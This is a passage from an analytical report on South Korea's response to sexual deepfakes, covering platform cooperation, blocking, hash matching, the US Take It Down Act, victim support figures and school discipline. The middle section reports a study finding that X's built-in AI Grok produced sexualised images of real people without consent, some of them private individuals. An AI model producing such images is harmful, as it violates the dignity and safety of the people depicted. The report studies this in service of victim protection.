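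Telegram was probably a small part of that total. If each of its 1,000 or so sets of data was a response to one request, it received fewer than 1,100 requests by June 2025, about 4 percent of 26,697. Without Telegram, the response rate would be only slightly lower, at about 56 percent. The two counts may also cover different periods. Jung gives no dates for the larger one, which could include years when Telegram was still ignoring the police.

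Other platforms may therefore cooperate poorly even though Telegram's rate is high, and some offenders have been moving to apps such as Signal, whose operators give police less help. Neither percentage measures how many offenders police identified. A company can answer a request by saying it has no records, and even a complete reply may lead only to an account the offender has abandoned.

### What blocking can do

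The content regulator reviews material on foreign sites and asks the sites to remove it. Kim Byung-joon, who leads the regulator's team for preventing the spread of such images, told the forum that overseas sites rarely comply and that there is "no practical way to compel them". When a site refuses, the regulator's remaining option is to ask Korean internet providers to block access to the material.

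The original remains on the foreign server. People outside Korea can still open it, and anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere. Jung notes that it may also remain available through content delivery networks, companies that store copies of websites on servers around the world to make pages load faster. At the end of 2025, the support centre had a list of 26,658 sites it had come across while removing images for victims, and 95.5 percent of them ran on foreign servers, according to Pressian's *Digital Sex Crime Response Should Focus on Victims' Recovery* (2026).

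Blocking also works better against sites devoted to abuse than against Telegram. On an encrypted connection, an internet provider can usually see which site a customer is visiting but not which page. It can block an abuse site without harming anyone else, but to block one Telegram room, Korea would have to block the whole app and cut off all its lawful users.

Even so, blocking may protect victims of acquaintance humiliation better than its critics think. The viewers who can harm such a victim most are people who know her, and most of them live in Korea. Making a site hard to reach from Korea could prevent much of that harm, even if strangers abroad can still see the picture.

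This helps only if the regulator acts quickly. Kim said that it aims to review and block material within 24 hours of learning about it. But after its members' terms ended, it had no working membership and could not act for ten months, leaving 69,000 items unhandled. The regulator has since reopened under a new Korean name, which translates roughly as the Broadcasting, Media and Communications Review Commission, and its caseload of deepfake videos for the year had passed 17,000 by August, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

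Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, wants the government to judge its performance by how long it takes to block an image after a victim first reports it, according to the Hankyoreh's report on the forum. The government usually publishes the total number of deletions, which can rise even as victims wait longer.

### What joining the Budapest Convention would change

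At the same forum, Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, called for "Korean desks", liaison offices in the countries where the large platforms are based. He also urged Korea to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty to help countries investigate across borders. The Council invited Korea in 2023, but Korea has not yet joined.

Membership would help most in preserving evidence that might otherwise be deleted. Companies delete old login records, often before one country's prosecutors have finished asking another's for help. The Convention requires each member to be able to order the rapid preservation of stored data, including at another member's request, and to staff a 24-hour contact point. The United States, home to many of the largest platforms, is a member, so American authorities could have a suspect's records preserved for Korean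 police during the slower process of obtaining them.

The treaty binds governments and would not give Korea power over foreign companies. It would help little with a company based outside its member countries, and it does not require platforms to remove images. Choung has more hope for a newer United Nations treaty on cybercrime, which he thinks could spare Korea from making a separate agreement with each app. That treaty had not taken effect when he spoke in early 2025.

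### Hash matching and the first copy

Removing an image is of limited use if someone can post it again an hour later. Hash matching is meant to prevent this. The service converts each picture it has found to be abusive into a short string of numbers, called a hash, and keeps a list of these hashes. When a user uploads a picture, the service computes its hash and checks it against the list before the post appears.

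To find copies of an image, services generally use perceptual hashes, digital fingerprints that are similar for pictures that look similar, so a resized copy may still match. Services can share these fingerprints without sharing the pictures. Through StopNCII, which several social media companies have joined, an adult victim can create the fingerprint on her own phone without sending the image to anyone.

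Li and colleagues point out that edited copies can still get past hash matching. More fundamentally, hash matching cannot recognize a new deepfake, because the image's fingerprint is not on any list until somebody finds the image and reports it. By then a bot may have made ten other fakes from the same photograph, each with its own fingerprint. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* warns that victims, who have to file the requests themselves, could find it hard to keep up. Hash matching is therefore useful against a picture that people keep reposting for years, but it cannot catch a fake that someone has just made to share with classmates.

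### Korea's filtering rules

In 2020, after the Nth Room case, South Korea's parliament amended the Telecommunications Business Act to make online services delete illegal sexual images, including deepfakes, when they learn of them. Since December 2021, larger services have also had to compare uploaded videos with fingerprints of material the content regulator has reviewed. They must also restrict searches for such material and give users a way to report it.

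The filtering applies to public spaces, such as message boards and KakaoTalk's open group chats, but not to private conversations. Korean companies introduced the checks, and some users complained of censorship, but the rules did little about the closed Telegram rooms where offenders were sharing fakes of people they knew. The rules also have the weakness Kim described, since Korea has few ways to punish a foreign company that ignores them.

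Enforcement in 2026 relied mostly on coordination and blocking. In July, the gender equality ministry announced monthly meetings with police and the media regulators about deepfakes and illegal sites (Song, 2026, *Gender Equality Ministry and Police to Respond Jointly Every Month*). Heo wants parliament to go further by requiring foreign platforms to appoint a representative in Korea and to block abusive images in an emergency. A representative would give the authorities somebody to serve with an order, which would matter most for companies that want to do business in Korea. A site that exists to host abuse would probably ignore the requirement.

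### What happened when researchers reported images to X

There is experimental evidence that legal duties change what a platform does. In 2024, Li and colleagues used AI to create nude pictures of five fictional women, and checked with face recognition and image searches that the women did not resemble any real person. They posted the pictures 50 times from ten new X accounts, then reported half of the posts as copyright infringement, which American law requires X to act on, and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity.

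| | Copyright reports | Intimate-image reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time until removal | 20.3 hours on average | Still online after 21 days |
| Accounts that posted them | All 5 temporarily suspended | No action |

In a separate test, the researchers reported one copy of a picture, and X did not remove the duplicate, even when the same account had posted both.

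In Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Li concludes that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The gap between 25 and zero is too large to be chance, though the law may not explain all of it. Unlike the copyright form, the intimate-image form asked for official identification, which could have been a problem for reports about women who did not exist. The researchers also had to lengthen their copyright message because X rejected a short one. The posts averaged about eight views each, so the test cannot show how X treats an image that is spreading fast.

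Copyright is a poor remedy for victims. The right normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman may be able to use it for a selfie but not for a classmate's picture of her. She must also give her name and street address, and X passes her details to the user who posted the image. In cases of acquaintance humiliation, an offender could learn where to find her. The same team argues in *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) that copyright law exists to protect the owners of creative works and does not work well for people in intimate images.

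### America's 48-hour rule

The United States has since created a specific duty for platforms to remove intimate images, real or fake, at the request of the person shown. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply. According to the National Law Review, the request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about.

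The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. In *FTC begins enforcing TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the FTC (2026) announced a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X but not Telegram, to remind them of the deadline.

For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters checked 16 services three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report on all but Apple's App Store. Some routes were hard to find or open only to people with an account. Instagram's app offered its detailed form to users "in the US", so a Korean victim may not get the same help.

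The FTC also sent warning letters to a dozen nudify sites in May, mentioning civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But it accused the sites of failing to offer victims a way to request removal, so a site might respond by adding a form and keep making the images. In its template for the letters, the FTC states that they are not a formal finding that anyone has broken the law.

Prosecutors have gone further using other powers. The campaign group NCOSE reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security seized two domains that distributed sexual deepfakes, the first such seizures under the Act. In September, the FTC was still explaining to the public how to report a platform that misses the 48-hour deadline, and it does not appear to have sued one by then. The penalties are large enough to worry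 a big company, but platforms will have less reason to follow the rule if they learn that nobody collects the penalties.

### What researchers have measured since

No one seems to have repeated the X experiment since the 48-hour rule took effect, so it is too early to say whether the rule has closed the gap. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) examined three forums where people make sexual deepfakes and found that new American regulation did not suppress activity there. The paper appeared in February 2026, three months before platforms had to comply, so it offers little evidence about removal on mainstream services. It does suggest that a new law does not easily deter people on dedicated forums.

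The problem on X has changed since 2024 because users can now ask Grok, the platform's built-in AI system, to edit a photograph in a public reply. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image. About 3 percent contained a sexualised picture of a real person made without consent, and nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

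In these cases, X both makes and publishes the image. The image has an audience as soon as it is made, so a company that takes 48 hours to delete it leaves it up for much of the time people are looking. For such services, a removal deadline protects people less than refusing to make the image.

Victims also do most of the work. Li told Hindi that they still have to search for their own images, document them, report them, and start again when the images reappear on another site. *Mapping the Burden* (2026), a white paper published at Harvard, describes reporting systems as opaque and inconsistent. A law can make a platform answer reports faster, but someone has to know there is something to report, and women whose classmates share fakes in a closed chat room often don't.

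### Mistaken removals

A short deadline also gives companies a reason to delete images before checking them. The Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, but they can be fined for leaving up an abusive one. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "just remove it". She worries that people will file false reports against sex workers, transgender people and political speech that the government dislikes.

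The risk that platforms will remove lawful images is real, but its size is unknown because platforms have not published how many requests they receive or how many removals they reverse. Techdirt's article calls for these figures to be added to platforms' transparency reports, and Korea could require this. It would also help to let people appeal when their posts are removed, as long as the image stays down during the appeal, since losing a lawful picture for a week usually does less harm than leaving a fake online for that long.

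### Should platforms scan private chats?

Much of the abuse happens in closed chat rooms, so one proposal is to make messaging services check every picture users send. Privacy advocates object that this would mean searching everyone to catch a few. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company would have to weaken the encryption or put the scanner on people's phones. A government could later add political material to the list of forbidden pictures. A scanner that wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 10,000 would also raise 10,000 false alarms for every 100 million innocent pictures it checked.

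Compulsory scanning may damage prosecutions. When the government orders a company to search files, American courts can treat the company as an agent of the state, and the state normally needs a warrant. Pfefferkorn argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) that an FTC settlement over a platform's failure to block child abuse material had put such prosecutions at risk. Korean courts apply different rules, but Korean police often depend on evidence from American companies.

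Supporters of tougher duties can reply that most of what they want does not require scanning. Telegram's ordinary groups and channels are not end-to-end encrypted, so the company stores their contents on its own servers and can delete a room when a member, a victim or an undercover officer reports it. The records that led to Kim Nok-wan were account data. Handing over one suspect's login history with legal safeguards is far less intrusive than inspecting everyone's photographs, so privacy is a weak reason for a company to ignore a specific, lawful request.

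This reply does not solve the problem of chat rooms where every member is complicit and nobody reports anything, but scanning would struggle there too. Hash matching would miss new fakes, so the service would also need software that classifies images it has not seen before. Such software may recognise nudity, but it cannot determine whether the woman in the picture consented, and it could flag a couple's private photographs as easily as a deepfake.

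## The case for putting victims' needs first

Some people who work with victims judge a safeguard by what it does for the woman in the images. They want to know whether fewer people she knows see the images, whether she learns who made them, and whether she can return to school or work without others bringing them up. They welcome a rise in arrests or deletions only if it makes her life better, because she may still be unable to face her classmates after a court jails the offender and a platform deletes the images.

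The argument is partly about money. In June 2026, a national network of centres for sexually exploited minors condemned the government's tough line on digital sex crimes as half a policy because it neglected the protection of victims. The network's 17 centres offer legal, medical and psychological help, and support with schooling and job training. Each has three counsellors and must compete for its funding every three years. In 2025 the 51 counsellors supported 1,226 children, or about 24 each. The support centre, which is separate from this network, has also had to serve a growing number of people with a small staff.

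### What victims ask for

In late 2024 the education ministry asked pupils what help someone would need after a deepfake crime. Baek and Park report that 85.0 percent chose removal of the images, 74.2 percent a fast investigation, and 71.9 percent the deletion and protection of personal information. The ministry surveyed pupils in general, so the answers show what teenagers expect to need, which may differ from what victims find they need. The high score for personal information makes sense, since a phone number or school name posted with a picture lets strangers reach the victim. Since October 2024, the law has required the state to help remove such details as well as the images.

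Schools seem to have put reporting to the police ahead of getting images removed. Between January and 6 September 2024, the ministry counted 434 reports from schools, involving 617 victims. The police received 350 of these reports, but only 184 led to a referral for help with removing images, the kind of help that pupils ranked highest. Some families may have contacted the support centre themselves, and some images may have been in chat rooms that nobody could get into.

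The victims CNN interviewed all wanted heavier punishment, so victims' needs should not be treated as opposed to the protesters' demands. They also hoped other women would get more support from the police and courts than they had. Ruma, whose complaint began the Seoul National University case, said tougher sentences did nothing for the many women whose abusers were still free.

For *Women's Experiences of Digital Sexual Violence*, Kim Ji-hyun and Chun Jong-serl (2021) interviewed Korean women in depth about abuse by men they were dating. They describe a cycle in which a woman gives in to pressure, begins to recognise the abuse and resists, becomes frustrated, gives up, and later becomes aware of the abuse again. Because a video can spread without limit, the women faced stigma online and in daily life long after the relationship ended. The researchers called for trained counsellors who could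 help in an emergency, an integrated support centre, and a single online system for removing videos.

That study came out three years before the Telegram scandal and dealt with partners, but many victims in 2024 did not know who had targeted them. Cha and colleagues found that little academic work on digital sexual violence in Korea went beyond law and criminology, especially for recent cases. Their 2026 history relies on news coverage, legal documents and earlier research instead of new interviews. Most of what is known about deepfake victims' needs therefore comes from journalists and victim support organisations.

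### Blame, gossip and fear

Much of the damage comes from how other people react. Baek and Park reprint a case from a 2024 guidebook by the Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea, the public body that runs the support centre. A man secretly filmed himself having sex with a woman he had briefly dated, and the video spread with her name and year of birth. A colleague took her aside to ask whether it was her, then told others at the company. Her employer pressured her, and she resigned. Her family asked how she had been behaving for this to happen. A stranger offered to help delete the video if she met him.

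The video in this case was real, but a fake posted with a woman's name can lead to the same messages and rumours. Victims of fakes may also have to convince people that something serious has happened. A high school teacher whose face a pupil had put on nude photos told CNN that she kept reading comments asking why this was a crime when it wasn't her real body.

The gender equality ministry's 2025 survey of 10,151 people on sexual violence suggests that such reactions are common. Jung (2026) reports in *Digital sex crimes by intimate partners increase share of total, report finds* that 16 percent of women who had experienced sexual violence recalled hearing that talking about it would not help them, and 12.6 percent that they had given the offender an opportunity. Only 2.8 percent had gone to the police. These figures cover every kind of sexual violence, so the rates for deepfakes could differ.

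Teenagers are also reluctant to tell anyone. Asia Business Daily's *60% of Teen Victims of Online Sexual Exploitation "Told No One"* describes a ministry survey of 4,203 middle and high school pupils, 201 of whom had received unwanted sexual approaches online. Of those 201, 62.9 percent had told nobody, and only about 4 percent had used a platform's reporting tools. An unwanted message differs from a deepfake, and a pupil may just block the sender. But if pupils respond to deepfakes similarly, a safeguard that starts only when a victim fills in a form will miss most victims.

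The guidebook advises people who come across a sexual image of someone they know not to contact her. It suggests that they instead ask a specialist organisation what to do, or report the image to the police or the content regulator. This would have been a relief to the woman in the guidebook's case. She had begun to fear the sound of her phone because whenever she started to recover, someone else wrote to ask whether the video was of her.

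The advice is harder to apply to a woman who does not know about the image. Cha and colleagues argue that each new technology has made this abuse harder for victims to notice. A woman who does not know that members of a chat room have her address cannot take precautions or ask for help. A police officer or trained counsellor should probably tell her once, and arrange support at the same time, so that she does not hear it from one acquaintance after another.

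The most common type of harm among the support centre's clients in 2025 was "distribution anxiety", which the centre records when someone is afraid that an image will spread. Baek and Park note that people may also fear that an image exists without knowing whether it does, and that some offenders exploit this by threatening to release pictures they do not have.

Baek and Park also point out a gap in the law. If a woman agreed to a sexual video during a relationship and later asks her former partner to delete it, he commits no crime by keeping it, and she can do little until he threatens her or shares it. They want parliament to make it an offence to keep the video after such a request. The law protects victims of sexual deepfakes better in this respect, because possessing one is a crime and police can act before it spreads. Debate about whether the possession offence deters anyone tends to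 overlook this benefit.

### How the support centre handles a case

A victim can contact the national centre in Seoul or one of 17 regional centres, which now share a telephone number, 1366. A counsellor records what happened and works out what the victim needs. According to the Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea's *Trends in image deletion support in South Korea*, the services include counselling, image removal, checks for reposts, and referral to police, lawyers and doctors.

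Staff also collect evidence for prosecutors. They need to do this before asking a site to delete anything, because removal may destroy the link between a post and the account that published it.

They then look for copies. *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in *The Straits Times*, describes 23 women who search the web and send removal requests, backed by the threat of legal action. They have their own AI tools, including a system that detects exploitative material and messages aimed at children.

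At the end of 2025, 70.8 percent of the sites on the centre's list used servers in the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes*. The centre has therefore connected its system to that of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of online child sexual abuse, so that requests can pass between them quickly. It has also started working with Britain's Internet Watch Foundation on images hosted in countries such as the Netherlands and Russia. Both organisations specialise in images of children, so these arrangements will probably help adult victims less. Sites that refuse to cooperate can be blocked as a last resort.

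The centre keeps checking after a removal because people repost the images. The emotional strain on victims makes the work urgent. Asia Business Daily's *A Night-and-Day Battle Against Digital Sexual Crimes* describes how Park Sung-hye, the head of the removal team, gets up at two in the morning for emergency requests. She had deleted 18,760 videos in the previous year.

The help a victim gets besides removal depends partly on where she lives. Baek and Park found large differences between the regional centres. Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, opened the first provincial support centre in 2021, with its own removal system, lawyers and therapists. A reorganisation later cut its staff from about 20 to 13. The ministry planned to provide three workers for each regional centre from 2026. Baek and Park recommend two or three more in most regions, depending on population. They also recommend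 linking the national centre's removal system to those that some provinces have.

### What the figures for 2025 count

In 2025 the centre helped 10,637 people, three-quarters of them women and girls, and recorded 318,020 items of removal work, about 30 for each person. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) compares the centre's 3,052 clients aged 19 or under with 111 in 2018, the year it opened. All these figures cover every type of digital sex crime, including secret filming and the sharing of real intimate videos.

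The centre probably removed fewer than the 318,000 videos and photos that The Straits Times reported it "pulled down". That figure seems to count removal requests, some of which sites will have ignored. According to Jung, more than 90 percent of the centre's roughly 352,000 services in 2025 involved such requests, and 318,020 is 90 percent of that total.

Sites devoted to illegal or harmful content accounted for 51.6 percent of the removal work, search engines for 25.3 percent and social media for 13.5 percent. Removing a search result can matter a great deal to a victim because it may stop an employer from finding the picture by searching her name, but the picture stays online. The same image can also appear many times in the total if people have posted it on many sites.

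Asia Business Daily's account of the centre's annual report does not include a success rate. To judge the work's value to victims, the public would need to know how many requests succeeded, how long they took, and how many images reappeared. Heo Min-sook proposed judging the content regulator by its speed, and the same test would suit the centre. Without such figures, the total of 318,020 shows a great deal of effort, but it could mean either that more images are disappearing or that staff must repeatedly request the removal of the same ones.

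Repeated removal requests appear to be a large part of the centre's work. The number of new clients fell by 10.3 percent in 2025, while the number receiving continuing support rose by 26.3 percent. Since the total rose by 3.2 percent to 10,637, about 4,800 must have been continuing clients. The ministry attributes this to images that keep circulating. The figures suggest that the centre keeps helping people after the first removal, but also that one round of requests did not solve the problem for nearly half of its clients.

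The centre records deepfakes as "synthesis and editing", a category that also includes fakes made with ordinary software. This category made up 9.2 percent of the harms the centre recorded, but a client can suffer several harms. If the centre counted each person once within the category, 1,616 people, or about 15 percent of its clients, were victims of fakes. Of these, 1,581 were women or girls, and 91.2 percent were in their twenties or younger. These figures don't show what share of removals involved deepfakes, which could be much smaller than 9.2 or 15 percent if most fakes stayed in closed chat rooms.

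The 2025 report described its count of deepfake victims as a rise of 16.8 percent, which implies about 1,380 victims in 2024. Baek and Park give a total of 1,807 for 2024. The institute must have counted the 1,807 in some other way, so the apparent drop from that total to the 2025 figure is not evidence of a trend.

### The soldier whose images stayed out of reach

Removal was never possible for some clients. A 33-year-old member of the military, whom The Straits Times identifies only by her surname, Kim, found in 2024 that someone had shared deepfakes of her on encrypted apps. The centre's specialists could not reach the images. Her case would count as a failure if the centre were judged by the number of images it deleted.

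Kim nevertheless said the centre's support had "healed" her. It helped pay for a diagnosis of her trauma, which she could use as evidence in court, and guided her through the legal process. "Navigating the whole legal procedure alone while suffering trauma would have been impossible," she said. She did not think the centre was perfect, but believed it made a huge difference to people who would otherwise go through the experience alone.

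The diagnosis may have mattered in court as well as for her recovery, because medical evidence gives a judge who is inclined to play down the damage a reason to reconsider. Yet a diagnosis probably counts for no more in the centre's service total than one email to a website. In 2025 the centre provided about 34,000 services other than removal, roughly three per client. A government that wanted to raise its published totals would send more emails, but clients like Kim might benefit more from another counsellor.

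Kim's account shows what support can do for one person, but not how many others feel the same. Women who were disappointed with the centre may be less likely to appear in an article about it. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who studies image-based abuse, told AFP that Korea was "leading the way" in providing such support. This is an informed opinion about the range of services, but it isn't based on a measurement of how victims fare. Researchers could measure this by asking clients about their symptoms, sleep and attendance at work or school when they first contact the centre and again a year later. They could also compare regions where the same help is easier or harder to get.

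### When victims investigate

Victims in the Seoul National University case knew it would help to find out who was doing this to them. After the police had failed to find out, the journalist Won Eun-ji did so by going undercover. Her work also gave police a way to link the anonymous Telegram account to a person without any data from Telegram. When officers confronted the suspect, Won sent the account a message, and CNN reported that his phone made a sound.

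The main offender was sentenced to nine years in prison and his accomplice to three and a half. Ruma had not expected the first court to give the sentence prosecutors asked for. The court described the harm in terms close to the victims' own, saying the men had chosen their targets "as if they were hunting prey" and destroyed their dignity. Ruma was happy with the judgment but did not yet feel relieved.

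The teacher who spoke to CNN had a similar experience. In July 2023, a pupil showed her some sexualised photographs on Twitter that someone had taken of her in the classroom. Two days later, fake nudes with her face appeared. Police told her that all they could do was ask Twitter for the user's details. She and a colleague who had also been secretly photographed thought this would take too long, so they investigated the case themselves. They identified a quiet pupil whom nobody had suspected, and prosecutors charged the pupil.

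Both cases ended with an identified offender, which is more than many victims get, but they are a poor model for others. Won had experience infiltrating such rooms and could spend two years on the case. The teacher could recognise her classroom in the pictures and had a limited number of suspects, while a woman whose picture came from her public profile may have hundreds. Victims who investigate also have to keep looking at the images and the accompanying insults, and they can accuse the wrong person, as some internet users did in August 2024.

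People who put victims first see quick identification of the perpetrator as a form of support. A woman who learns which friend or colleague targeted her can avoid that person and stop suspecting the others. Telegram's cooperation with police since late 2024 may therefore have helped some victims as much as any counselling service, provided that police tell victims what they find.

### When the offender is a former partner

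Headlines in June and July 2026 drew attention to former partners. Edaily's *Former Lovers Are 42% of Digital Sex Crime Offenders* (2026) put their share at 42 percent, and Seoul Shinmun's *"Let's Get Back Together"* (2026) rounded it to 43. Both articles draw on the ministry's 2025 survey, whose finding is narrower than the headlines. Among women who said someone had made or shared sexual images of them without consent, 42.5 percent named a former partner as the offender. The figure covers both real and fake images.

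The table shows the answers that Jung reports for women in this group.

| Offender named | 2022 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Former partner | 13.8% | 42.5% |
| Current boyfriend | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| Husband | 6% | 13.4% |

With men included, the share who named a former partner as the perpetrator rose from 9.3 percent in 2022 to 30.2 percent, according to VOI's *South Korean Sexual Deepfake Case, Former Partner Often the Perpetrator*.

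None of this shows that former partners make 42 percent of deepfakes. The survey combined fakes with secret filming and the sharing of real videos, and a former partner is more likely than a classmate to have real videos. It covered people aged 19 to 64, so it left out schoolgirls, who were a large share of the victims in 2024. Women who had not discovered the images could not report them, and a woman who found images of herself in an anonymous chat room might not know who was responsible. Most respondents will not have experienced this kind of abuse, and if only a few dozen women had, chance could explain part of the jump.

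The support centre's records differ from the survey's findings, although they also show a rise. In 2025 the centre recorded 1,301 cases in which the offender had a close relationship with the victim, 29.8 percent more than in 2024, but in 3,088 cases the victim could not identify the offender. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because the centre sees many children and people may be more likely to seek its help when an image is on the open internet than when a former boyfriend has it on his phone.

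Kim Seong-cheol, a director general at the ministry, told reporters that generative AI had played a significant role in the changes since 2022. That is plausible, because a man who has no intimate pictures of his former girlfriend can now use AI to make fake ones. But without separate results for fakes, the survey is not enough to confirm it.

In the case Seoul Shinmun reported, a man made deepfakes of his former girlfriend and used her acquaintances and employer to threaten her. Experts told the newspaper that platforms should take more responsibility, but a platform could have done little about a man who already knew where she worked. Deleting the deepfakes would not have stopped him from making more. A woman in this position needs protection from the man as well as the images, and may have to tell her employer about the fakes before he does.

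Korea's laws on stalking and domestic violence may be more useful here than its rules for platforms. In June 2026, 16 bills on violence between partners were before parliament, including amendments to both laws. The ministry said it would press ahead with legislation.

### What victims' accounts leave out

The strongest reason not to rely on victims' needs alone is that the people a safeguard helps most may never know it. If an AI service refuses to make a fake, or a boy decides not to ask for one, there is no victim to describe the benefit. A government that funded only what victims asked for would spend heavily on removal and counselling and might neglect measures that would have protected many women from the abuse.

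Victims' interests can also conflict. An undercover officer may have to stay in a chat room for months to identify its members, as happened in Busan, while the members go on sharing pictures. Closing the room at once would help the women whose images are there, but the offenders might start another and find new targets. Telling those women early could help them protect themselves, but it could also alert the offender if one of them confronts a man she suspects. Police have to weigh these risks case by case, and the principle of putting victims first does not settle which victims should take priority.

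Kim Yeo-jin, who heads the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, a non-profit organisation that works with victims, told AFP that "no amount of removal efforts will be enough" without greater gender equality and better teaching about it in schools. The growing number of people who need continuing support partly supports her argument. But education works slowly, if at all, and it cannot help a woman whose picture is already online.

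## The case for prevention in schools

Police and platforms usually act only after someone has made an image. Women's groups, many teachers and some police officers want to reach boys before that. They think the abuse begins with how boys learn to see girls and what boys learn to treat as a joke.

Kim Yeo-jin of the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center spoke at a rally in Seoul on 6 September 2024. She said that since the campaign against Soranet, the state had set up specialist police teams, funded help for victims and made one kind of conduct after another a crime, yet similar cases kept happening. She argued that this was because the reforms had left out the cause, which she identified as men's power over women, misogyny and structural discrimination (*Collected Speeches from the Emergency Rally on Telegram Deepfake Sexual Violence*, YWCA, 2024).

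Jung quotes Cho Seung-no, a Seoul police team leader who spoke at Amnesty's forum in August 2026, as saying that many young people "lack a sense of wrongdoing" and seem to treat fakes as entertainment to share with friends. Speakers at the forum called for lessons on responsible online behaviour ("digital citizenship") and on the harm sexual deepfakes cause.

These explanations call for different lessons. Learning what a fake does to the girl might stop a boy who thinks it is a harmless prank, but it is less likely to stop a boy who makes one to humiliate her, because he already knows that it hurts.

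### What pupils told the education ministry

The education ministry surveyed 2,145 pupils in the first and second years of middle and high school between 5 and 27 November 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenagers Who Answered "Deepfake Is a Crime" Cited 'Joke' as the Cause* reports that 89.4 percent called the fakes a crime that deserves punishment. Girls were more likely to say so (95.1 percent) than boys (83.3 percent). Almost all the other boys answered "I don't know", and only about one in a hundred chose anything else. Open approval was very rare, although pupils answering a ministry survey three months after the scandal would have known which answer adults wanted.

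The ministry also asked why these crimes happen in schools. Pupils could choose more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
| As a prank | 54.8% |
| Sexual curiosity | 49.3% |
| Offenders think nobody will catch them | 44.1% |
| Punishment is weak even if someone does | 38.2% |
| Offenders don't think it is seriously wrong | 31.4% |

Officials took the first two answers as a reason to teach pupils how serious the crime is. But fewer than a third of pupils thought offenders failed to see it as seriously wrong, and more pupils thought offenders expected to get away with it. Someone who expects not to be caught usually knows he is breaking a rule. All these answers are only guesses about other people's motives.

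In the survey, 13.6 percent of pupils said the victim was responsible for the spread of deepfake images, an attitude that lessons could address. After hearing about the cases, 34.9 percent of pupils had made an account private and 32.1 percent had deleted photos of themselves. A school that teaches girls only to hide their pictures may reinforce the idea that a victim was careless.

Most pupils wanted punishment as well as education. Asked what would prevent the fakes, 85.5 percent chose education and 79.8 percent chose quick and certain punishment. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeon-gyo-jo, 517 Victims of 'School Deepfake'... Relevant Ministries Take Emergency Measures*, the teachers' union that collected cases in August 2024 also wanted the state to punish people who possess or watch fakes.

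### Counting victims in schools

By 27 September 2024, schools had reported 833 victims that year: 799 pupils, 31 teachers and three other employees, according to Bernama's *799 STUDENTS VICTIMISED BY DEEPFAKE VIDEOS THIS YEAR* (2024). By mid-October the number of pupils had risen only to 814, so the surge in reports that followed the August lists had nearly stopped. Of the 516 reports made by then, 284 came from high schools, 215 from middle schools and 17 from elementary schools, according to the Asia Business Daily.

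The figures schools reported probably miss most victims. In the ministry's survey, 2.8 percent of pupils said they had been harmed by an illegal deepfake made from their photos or videos. Korea has roughly 2.6 million middle and high school pupils, so if the sample was representative, about 70,000 had been victims. The true number could be much lower if the sample was unrepresentative or if some pupils counted milder misuse of a photo. Even 7,000 victims would be several times the number schools reported.

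The union's count of 517 victims, by contrast, may have been too high. Only 16 teachers and 13 pupils had seen the fakes themselves. The others included people who had received threats, and some of those making the threats had no fake.

### How schools punished offenders

When a pupil accuses another of making a deepfake, a local committee on school violence decides the penalty. These committees handled 629 deepfake cases between 2022 and August 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn* (2024). In 347 cases, or 55 percent, the penalty left no mark on the pupil's school record. In 99 cases, the committee moved the offender to another class or school or expelled them. The committees expelled only two pupils (0.3 percent of cases, which the newspaper misprinted as three percent).

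Few offenders are expelled, partly because Korean schools cannot expel anyone in compulsory education, which lasts until the end of middle school. Jeon Su-min, a lawyer, told the newspaper that penalties are also light because committees regard deepfakes as less serious, since the offender never confronts the victim in person, and because they see no point in moving an offender who is already in a different class.

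The cases also varied in seriousness. In one, a pupil made a picture of a teacher and a classmate kissing. In others, pupils sent a victim's personal details and fakes to the operators of humiliation rooms. A mild penalty may be right for the kissing picture, especially since a mark on a school record can hurt a university application years later, but it is much harder to justify for pupils who sent material to those operators.

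Penalties also seem to have depended on where the pupil lived. Committees imposed the heavier penalties in 9 percent of cases in Seoul, 12 percent in Gyeonggi and 19 percent in the rest of the country. Some regions may have had worse cases, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the education ministry's assurance that deepfakes led to severe punishment.

Discipline matters for prevention because other pupils see what happens to the offender. If he returns to class with a clean record, his friends may conclude that adults also think the deepfake was a joke, despite what pupils are taught in lessons. Figures for cases since August 2024 would show whether the committees have become stricter.

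Teachers were increasingly among the victims. A committee that protects teachers' rights received no reports of deepfakes in 2022, eight in 2023 and 20 in the first part of 2024. That autumn, a teachers' federation surveyed 3,537 teachers about graduation albums, the portrait books that schools give to graduating students. According to The Korea Times' *Nine in 10 teachers fear deepfake abuse from graduation album photos* (2024), 93.1 percent feared that someone would misuse the photos, and nearly 70 percent wanted schools to stop making the albums. More than a fifth of class teachers had already left their pictures out.

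### What schools and police teach

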